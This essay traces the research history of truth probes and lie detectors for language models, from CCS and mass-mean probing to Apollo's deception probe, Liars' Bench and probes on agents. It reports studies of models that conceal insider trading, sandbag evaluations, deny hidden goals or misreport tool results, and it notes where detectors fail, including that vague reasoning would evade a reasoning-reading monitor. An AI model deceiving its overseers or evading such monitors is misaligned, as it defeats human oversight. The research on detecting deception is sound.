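A probe that gives 0.7 to "*x* is true and commonly believed" and 0.3 to its opposite can be as consistent as a probe for truth. Farquhar and colleagues later proved a stronger result about the CCS loss.

Even if a probe's probabilities are accurate, they might not be the model's own. Suppose you forecast share prices by predicting the opposite of what your uncle says, because he is always wrong. Your forecasts depend entirely on his advice, but he doesn't believe them. A probe could likewise use information in the activations to compute a probability that the model itself never computes.

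Levinstein and Herrmann therefore borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The forecasts in the example fail the second condition because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. To test whether a model uses the pattern a probe finds, researchers need experiments that edit activations, such as ITI.

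None of this led Levinstein and Herrmann to conclude that language models lack beliefs. They disagreed with critics who had argued that a system that only predicts the next word cannot have beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies, they argued, and tracking the truth may similarly help a model predict text. Azaria and Mitchell had given much the same reason for expecting SAPLMA to work. On this view, whether models track the truth is largely an empirical question.

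They also suggest testing for degrees of belief by telling the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then labelling the statement "The ball drawn is purple" with 0.4 instead of true or false. CCS would be a poor choice for this test because its confidence penalty pushes every probability towards 0 or 1.

### Cleaner data and mass-mean probing

Four months later, Marks and Tegmark introduced their subject by citing the ELK report for the goal, then SAPLMA, ITI and CCS together in one sentence. They took the failure on negated statements as a reason to build better data, and credited Levinstein and Herrmann with the idea of varying sentence structure with "not", "and" and "or".

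Each of their main datasets follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "*x* is larger than *y*", and has a counterpart with the opposite meaning. The negated sentences also help distinguish truth from likelihood. The correlation between a sentence's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for the plain city sentences and −0.63 for the negated ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France a higher probability than any other country.

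Marks and Tegmark trained a probe for likelihood on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. It accurately separated true from false statements in plain Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood correlate, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they don't. The probes trained on factual statements were therefore detecting more than plausible wording.

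Training on statements together with their opposites made probes more accurate on other datasets. For probes trained on sentences about cities, most of the gain was on other sentences containing "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements about numbers also helped, although neither kind contains a negation. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on these number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

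They explain the gain by the shortcut of detecting things that go together, which works on plain sentences and backfires on negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark also turned the direction that ITI used for steering into a classifier, which they called mass-mean probing. If **μ**⁺ and **μ**⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements, then

**θ** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻ and *p* = σ(**θ**·**x**).

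When the test statements resemble the training ones, they use *p* = σ(**θ**ᵀΣ⁻¹**x**) instead. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the two groups, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth. They point out that this version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936.

#### Making a model treat false statements as true

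The most direct evidence on whether the model uses truth directions came from editing its activations. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled Spanish translations and then a new one, followed by "This statement is:". They recorded *d*, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They added a truth direction to activations near the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Most of the directions came from sentences about cities or numbers, so those edits had to work on a topic absent from the probe's training data.

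They measured the effect on false statements as

(*d* for edited false statements − *d* for false statements) / (*d* for true statements − *d* for false statements).

For example, if *d* averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raises the average for false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 1 means that, after the edit, the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives some results for LLaMA-2.

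| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain city sentences | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Plain city sentences | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Plain and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
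| Plain and negated | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across all the truth datasets. Its lead was usually wide in the smaller model and narrow in the larger one.

Part of this advantage may come from the size of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it to the average representation of false statements produces the same probe score as the average representation of true ones. For the mass-mean probe, the added vector is then the full difference between the two averages. For any other probe, it is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction, which is half as long as the full difference if the angle between the two is 60 degrees.

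The direction for likely text, shown in the last row of the table, made a poor truth probe but still changed the model's verdicts considerably. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements used for testing. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also concede that they cannot use such simple statements to distinguish truth from common belief.

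### A general direction and one that reverses

These experiments left open whether a model has one direction for truth, or different ones for plain and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues proposed that two directions are at work. They approximate the activation of a statement in dataset *i* as

**a** = **μ**<sub>*i*</sub> + τ**t**<sub>G</sub> + τ*p***t**<sub>P</sub>,

where **μ**<sub>*i*</sub> is the dataset's average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction **t**<sub>G</sub> points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**<sub>P</sub> points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Ordinary least squares gives both directions.

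A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no way to tell the two apart. There, true and false activations differ by 2(**t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>), so suppose the probe uses **t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>, and the two directions are at right angles. After subtracting the dataset's average, it gives a true affirmative statement the score

(**t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>)·(**t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>) = ‖**t**<sub>G</sub>‖² + ‖**t**<sub>P</sub>‖²

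and a true negated statement the score

(**t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>)·(**t**<sub>G</sub> − **t**<sub>P</sub>) = ‖**t**<sub>G</sub>‖² − ‖**t**<sub>P</sub>‖².

If **t**<sub>P</sub> is longer than **t**<sub>G</sub>, the second score is negative and the probe classifies the true statement as false. This happens, for example, with the invented values **t**<sub>G</sub> = (2, 0) and **t**<sub>P</sub> = (0, 3).

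| Statement | Activation minus average | Score along **t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub> | Score along **t**<sub>G</sub> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, affirmative | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| False, affirmative | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| True, negated | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| False, negated | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

The probe along **t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub> gets every negated statement wrong. If the lengths were swapped, a true negated statement would score 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe would be right, though by a smaller margin than on affirmative statements. The score for negated statements doesn't depend on **t**<sub>G</sub> and **t**<sub>P</sub> being at right angles, because the terms that multiply one by the other cancel.

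Averaging over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements also cancels **t**<sub>P</sub>, which explains why training on both kinds works. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may therefore have found truth mixed with something else, rather than just a substitute for it. This explanation fits their results only approximately, because their probes were nonlinear and they did not subtract an average for each topic.

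In LLaMA3-8B, **t**<sub>G</sub> separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues looked for further directions by adding German sentences and statements joined by "and" or "or", but found no third one of similar importance.

They built a classifier called TTPD, which combines **t**<sub>G</sub> with a second direction that separates negated from affirmative statements. The second direction is used to adjust the threshold. They compared TTPD with other linear probes trained on the same simple statements, then had the model play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The table gives accuracy in percent.

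| Method | New topics | Role-play replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression did best on new topics, but the four methods differed much more on role-play. A high score on simple statements is therefore a poor guide to which probe will transfer. However, the role-play test used only 104 replies, which the first author selected by hand from the model's 208 because they were unambiguously truthful or false. A detector in real use would also have to handle ambiguous replies.

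### One truth direction or many

Bürger and colleagues called their two-dimensional structure universal because it appeared in several families of models. Others have asked whether one direction also works across tasks such as answering questions, summarising and arithmetic.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a single boundary between correct and incorrect answers across many tasks. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, the test used for ITI, was 82% accurate on that test but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight, which belong to three other kinds of task. LLaMA2-7b-chat gave these results in percent:

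| Method | Average accuracy on new kinds of task |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is right | 64.8 |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7 |

Variety mattered far more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The mass-mean probe reached 77% on Mistral-7b. These results support a shared signal, but 70% accuracy is modest when guessing gives 50%. A probe could also gain a little accuracy by recognising GPT-4's style, because the researchers had GPT-4 write the false answers for many text-generation datasets.

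Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes to recognise correct answers on different tasks and found that the probes' weights had little in common. Probes restricted to a few of the numbers in an activation used almost entirely different ones for different tasks. Mixtures of probes also failed to transfer, probably because the activations for each task form a separate cluster.

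The latest evidence on this side comes from *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which compares directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. No pair scored above 0.31, and most scored between −0.17 and 0.17.

#### Why dissimilar probes can agree

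Ying and colleagues argue that neither poor transfer nor low cosine similarity shows that a general direction is missing. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike, but activations vary mostly along a few of them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model they studied, an activation has 8,192 numbers, and its effective dimensionality on their data was below 100. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

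**w**<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ**w**<sub>B</sub> / √[(**w**<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ**w**<sub>A</sub>)(**w**<sub>B</sub>ᵀΣ**w**<sub>B</sub>)].

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests the probes are nearly opposite. The variance-weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes mostly give high scores to the same statements.

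On their data, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. The fit is so close partly because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly always right on it, so a probe that agrees with it must also be accurate. The result is still a good reason not to infer separate notions of truth from low ordinary cosines.

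Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for every kind of statement to ones that work for only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. Their datasets cover truths by definition, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these five categories transferred well to the other four, which is hard to explain unless all five share a signal.

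The probes failed to transfer to lies that flatter users, and also to statements made after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues count true statements made after this prompt as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that kept tracking literal truth would therefore have ranked the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The probes scored close to chance, so the instruction seems to have changed the signal itself.

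Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together and take its success as evidence of a general truth direction. This is weaker evidence than transfer to a dataset the probe has never seen. Suppose truth affects only the first number of an activation in one task and only the second number in another. A probe with weights (1, 1) would handle both tasks, even though they have no truth direction in common. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model, pushing along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better at preferring correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction may similarly be a combination of specific ones, which would make it useful for monitoring but not for steering.

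The dispute is also about how a model processes the statement. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain sentences about cities classified such sentences almost perfectly but got almost all negated ones wrong.

Bürger's algebra shows why. At layer 7, **t**<sub>P</sub> accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and **t**<sub>G</sub> for about 0.10. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, a true plain sentence scores 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48 and a true negated one scores 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed in a closely related model, both shares were about 0.33, so the negated sentence scores about 0. In later layers **t**<sub>G</sub> has the larger share, so the negated sentence's score is positive.

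Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. But depth cannot fully explain the failures on negation, because Levinstein and Herrmann read the last layers of an older model and still got reversed answers. In a comparison by Bao and colleagues, the negation problem disappeared in a much larger model, which suggests that the model's ability also matters.

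Wording and difficulty also affect how well truth probes generalize. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions they found were almost at right angles to those found without the question. They also wrote statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three.

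Some of these failures may have occurred because the model could not judge the harder statements correctly, rather than because of a problem with truth directions. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether it could, and a probe cannot find an answer that the model has not computed. The longer lists are an exception. The second probe scored 0.82 on them, so the activations there carry some information about truth that the first probe missed.

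The evidence fits a truth signal that simple factual statements share, at least in the middle and later layers of capable models. This signal weakens as the task, the instructions or the reason for a falsehood changes. The evidence gives less support to the idea that models have completely separate notions of truth. The disagreement matters less in practice for lie detection than it might seem, because both sides find that a probe trained on one kind of falsehood can miss another.

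### What the merger does to credit

The tests are still fairly easy to credit to particular researchers. Azaria and Mitchell, and then Marks and Tegmark, supplied most of the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work was partly funded by backers of alignment research, added the negated science statements and made negation a standard test. Poulis and colleagues built their counting tasks on Marks and Tegmark's city sentences.

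The origin of mass-mean probing is also clear, and ELK contributed to it at most indirectly, through the influence of CCS on ITI.

The origin of training on opposites is harder to identify. CCS had already shown that comparing a claim with its opposite was useful, and Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that probes trained only on plain statements fail on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark used the same sentences both as extra training data for ordinary probes and as contrast pairs for CCS.

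Credit for the problem is even harder to assign. Liu et al., Bürger et al., Ying et al. and Poulis et al. all cite CCS, SAPLMA, ITI, and Marks and Tegmark, but none cites the ELK report. Liu et al. wanted to detect hallucinations and Bürger et al. wanted to detect lies, but they trained similar probes and built on the same earlier work. Any of these groups could have picked up ELK's question from Marks and Tegmark without reading ARC's report, or could have started from hallucination and not needed the question. Their citations are consistent with either history, so the evidence on whether ELK made truth probes appear sooner has to come mainly from before October 2023.

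## What today's lie detectors are made of

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a lie detector for the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Several groups have since rebuilt it or used it as a baseline. It is a linear probe, and most of its parts came from earlier work.

### How Apollo's probe works

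SAPLMA and similar truth probes learned from a mixture of true and false statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used only true ones and varied the instructions instead. Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the recipe on a smaller model, describe it in detail:

1. Take a true sentence and cut off its last five words, leaving a fragment such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".
2. Insert this fragment as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive.
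3. Save the activations for the fragment at one layer.
4. Fit a logistic regression that separates the honest copies from the deceptive ones, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
5. Judge a new reply by scoring each of its tokens and averaging the scores.

For a reply of *n* tokens with activations **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, the final score is

*s* = (1/*n*) Σ (**w**·**x**ₜ + *b*).

The two copies of a fragment contain the same words, so the probe cannot separate them by wording. It cannot separate them by truth either, because each fragment could still end truthfully or falsely. The only remaining difference is the effect of the instruction, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took to represent the model's "intent" to complete the fact deceptively.

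They tested the probe on scenarios in which a model has a reason to deceive. In one, which originated with Scheurer and colleagues (2023), a model conceals insider trading. In another, from Benton and colleagues (2024), a model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC on such tests was above 0.96, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

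To use a detector, a developer also has to choose a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and reported that it then detected at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the detector scores a whole reply by the average score of its tokens. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies instead of 96% in one of Apollo's tests, in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie. The correction does not affect the AUROC figures, which do not depend on a threshold.

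The probe also flags honest text. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in which such probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. The probe may partly be separating recited facts from invention. Levy reported in 2024 that classifiers built on the data from representation engineering did this.

### Where the parts came from

The training sentences come from the dataset Azaria and Mitchell made for SAPLMA. Bajwa and Poesio give the number of true facts as 306, which is half of the 612 scientific facts in that dataset, so they are probably the true half of that topic, which ChatGPT wrote. Natarajan and colleagues say that Apollo took its facts from the instruction pairs of Zou and colleagues, so the sentences seem to have reached Apollo through Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering.

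Apollo's probe does not use the true/false labels, the main purpose of the original dataset. It needs only short factual sentences, and others would probably work. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pairs, facts, tokens and layers. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. These percentages depend on how varied the options are, and the researchers had written 57 instruction pairs. Still, SAPLMA's contribution to this detector looks easy to replace, unlike that of representation engineering.

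The table traces each part to the earliest source found. Cooney and colleagues use the definition in the last row, for which they cite Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and colleagues. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were more interested in the intent to deceive.

| Part | What the detector uses | Earliest source found | Line of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Linear classifier on a frozen model | Alain and Bengio, 2016 | Probing |
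| Training statements | 306 true facts | Azaria and Mitchell, 2023 | Hallucination detection |
| Instruction pairs | One fact after an honest and a deceptive instruction | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Representation engineering |
| Layer | One layer out of many | Alain and Bengio, 2016 | Probing |
| Tokens | Average score over the reply | Dale and colleagues, 2022 | Hallucination detection |
| Insider-trading test | Model conceals what it did | Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Research on AI deception |
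| Sandbagging test | Model underperforms on purpose | Benton and colleagues, 2024 | Research on AI deception |
| Definition of a lie | False statement that the model believes to be false | Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2023 | Lie detection from answers |

Some of these entries show only who did something first. Dale and colleagues averaged a measure over every word of a translation, but averaging is such an obvious step that Apollo could have come up with it independently. The link to Azaria and Mitchell is much firmer because Apollo used the same sentences.

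No part of the table comes directly from ELK. CCS is the most likely indirect source, because Zou and colleagues knew of it and, like Apollo's probe, it compares matched texts. CCS pairs one question with two opposite answers, while Apollo's probe pairs one answer with two opposite instructions. But experimenters in every field compare cases that differ in one respect, so the similarity is weak evidence that Apollo's pairs were based on CCS.

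The definition is closer to ELK's subject. The Diplomacy example in the CCS paper appeared nine months before Pacchiardi and colleagues published their detector.

### Detectors that ask questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi et al., 2023) detects lies from a model's output probabilities, without using its activations. After the model replied, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked it 50 unrelated yes/no questions and recorded how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each. A logistic regression on these 50 numbers then predicted whether the reply was a lie. The method can work only if lying changes how a model answers later questions.

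Cooney and colleagues report that the original detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on goal-directed lies. When they rebuilt it for 20 newer models, its median balanced accuracy was 0.81. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.) When they read the activations produced by the same 50 questions, the median fell to 0.76, so access to a model's internal states does not automatically give a better detector.

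One can also ask the model directly, as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. When Wang and colleagues compared many techniques on Anthropic's Claude models, asking a model to classify its own statements reached an average AUROC of 0.82, and truth probes did worse. The best detector, with 0.88, was a copy of the model fine-tuned on unrelated data to be honest.

The rules of that comparison resemble the ELK problem. Wang and colleagues let truth probes learn from ordinary true and false facts, but not from labels in the test settings, because a real model might have knowledge that people lack. In one setting, Claude followed an instruction written in a cipher and then denied knowing of it. Someone who can't read the cipher can't identify this lie from the text. Apollo's probe and the question-based detectors can follow the same rule, since they train on simple facts and have to transfer to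 harder cases.

Other researchers combine a question with a probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried adding "Was your last response deceptive?" to a conversation, filling in the answer "No", and reading the activations there. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe specifically for this purpose:

1. Ask a model which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.
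2. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral instructions.
3. Ask whether it lied in its last message.
4. Train the probe on the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no.

They compare this with an earlier probe from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave badly when it sees a trigger. Anthropic cautioned that its probes may have worked partly because of how researchers had inserted the triggers, and left open whether the signal would be as obvious in a naturally deceptive model.

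The latest version brings back something very like a CCS contrast pair. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ask a model, "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes." and "No." in turn, and subtract one probe score from the other. This removes whatever the conversation contributes to both scores. They don't credit this step to anyone, and they train their probe on labels, so at most they borrowed the pairs from CCS, not its unsupervised training.

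### Scores on different kinds of lie

Probes can easily score high on instruction pairs. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), for example, reports an AUROC of 0.999 on data in the style of representation engineering, for a model with only a billion parameters. A classifier given only the text scored 0.44 lower, so the probe was not just relying on the wording. But a score this close to perfect makes it hard to tell a good detector from a mediocre one.

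Natarajan and colleagues found much larger differences when they tested probes on ten datasets of lies that Gemma 2 9B wrote. Besides Apollo's default instructions, they tried 23 instruction pairs written for particular behaviours, such as bluffing or concealing facts. The table gives AUROC for some of the datasets and the average over all ten.

| Kind of lie | Default instructions | Best of the 23 pairs |
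| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing somebody of a falsehood in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the method works, because the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. A single pair chosen in advance averaged 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and match the probe to it. That advice helps only if a developer can name the kind of deception beforehand. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the difficulty is in getting probes to transfer to other datasets.

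#### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test more broadly how well lie detectors transfer. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B). Its seven datasets range from lies the models were told to tell to lies that have little to do with any instruction. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere.

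*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. A language model that read the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect false denials of knowledge because the transcripts don't show what the model being tested knows.

On these denials, the benchmark's main probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way but read it at the model's middle layer instead of layer 20. This probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but at the standard threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks lies above honest replies, so if every lie scored 3, every honest reply scored 1 and the threshold were 5, the AUROC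 would be perfect but the probe would flag nothing.

The change from 0.12 to 0.936 also qualifies Natarajan and colleagues' finding that layers hardly matter. They tested this on three datasets, none of which contained false denials of knowledge.

Even the 0.936 may depend a lot on wording. Most of the lies were denials and most of the honest replies were not, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues then compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read, "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, which is still above 0.733, a score that only one in 40 random directions exceeded.

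They also built a direction for knowledge by writing the same denials after 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, then taking the difference between the two sets' average activations. Its AUROC on the identical replies was 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral. It barely beat random directions on Qwen and failed to beat them on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. This part of a lie detector comes from research on whether a model knows an answer, which Al Zami and colleagues trace to Kadavath's group, among others. However, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly detect subject matter.

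None of their six detectors would be a reliable alarm. With thresholds that flagged 1% of a dataset's honest replies, the best detector caught 47% of the lies on average.

#### More elaborate probes

A linear probe could be too simple to detect so many kinds of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared seven types of probe on four of the benchmark's datasets, using Mistral's activations from a fifth and two thirds of the way through the model. The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary linear probe and an upper bound from a probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

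| Kind of lie | Linear, one fifth | Linear, two thirds | Upper bound, one fifth | Upper bound, two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing somebody in a game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

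A probe that multiplies pairs of features averaged 0.42, below the linear probe's 0.47. The two-dimensional method of Bürger and colleagues, which handles negation well, averaged 0.48, so neither method solved the problem of transfer.

The upper bounds show that activations differ between lies and honest replies within a dataset, but this difference need not be dishonesty, because a probe trained on the dataset can also use its wording and subject matter. Some labels are doubtful too. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check Llama's answers to the hazardous questions, it disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies. Some supposed lies may therefore be true, and Llama may have believed them.

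#### Models that researchers have trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues wanted to be sure that the statements they labelled as lies really were lies. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of failing maths questions on purpose. The models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers kept only cases in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use the feminine form "allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, and it often did.

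The table compares lies told on instruction with the lies these models tell. The last detector is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads both the reasoning and the reply.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
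| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | – | 0.82 | – | – |

Part of the drop for Apollo's probe again comes from its threshold, since its ranking remained better than chance. Cooney and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 Pro had an advantage because they had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Lies would be harder for it to detect if a model kept its reasoning vague.

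When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, instead of fine-tuning it to do so, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The drop in the probe's score therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning, not from the kind of secret. Apollo's probe was at chance in both versions, so it misses this kind of lie whether the model is instructed or fine-tuned to tell it.

In tests on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. This fits the view that capable models represent such things more clearly. The researchers nevertheless conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

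Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI dispute how far that conclusion extends. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained a larger probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens together. Nearly all the training transcripts contain evidence that exposes the lie, for instance when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They asked whether the probe would also detect lies that no reader could identify.

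Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the conversations are structurally identical, and the probe still flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones. Its AUROC was 0.995, whereas Cooney and colleagues got poor results in the same kind of setting. Cooney and colleagues had suggested more varied training data and probes that read several layers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used both, so the two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest.

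The same approach worked on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents were instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the two possible answers. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions, at a small fraction of the cost. The lead is slight, and the competing monitors did not see the agent's reasoning. They also acknowledge that their training data is largely artificial.

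In some work on agents, the probe is applied to a different model from the one suspected of lying. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected misleading reports by nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, and fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations can detect that a report contradicts an earlier tool result. But it has no access to the internal representations of the agent that wrote the report, so it is closer to an automated reader than to a solution to ELK.

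### Researchers who moved between the lines

Shared authors link today's lie detectors to CCS more clearly than the detectors' components do. *Liars' Bench* has four authors, including Walter Laurito and Sharan Maiya, who had tried to repair CCS in 2024, and Samuel Marks, who had used CCS in *The Geometry of Truth*. Marks and Fabien Roger, an early critic of CCS, both helped write Anthropic's comparison of lie detectors.

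People who repaired, criticised or extended CCS built both benchmarks. Burns and Ye, the CCS paper's first two authors, are not listed as authors on either. Apollo's probe fits this pattern less well, since none of its four authors worked on the CCS paper. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, gave feedback on Cooney's work, as did Laurito and Kretschmar, so the groups were at least in contact by 2026.

The name of the ELK problem also survived. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues published *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, about models that have learned a secret word but never output it. A second paper that year, co-written by Marks, introduced the models that conceal the user's gender. Kretschmar's group and Cooney's adapted that design for their tests.

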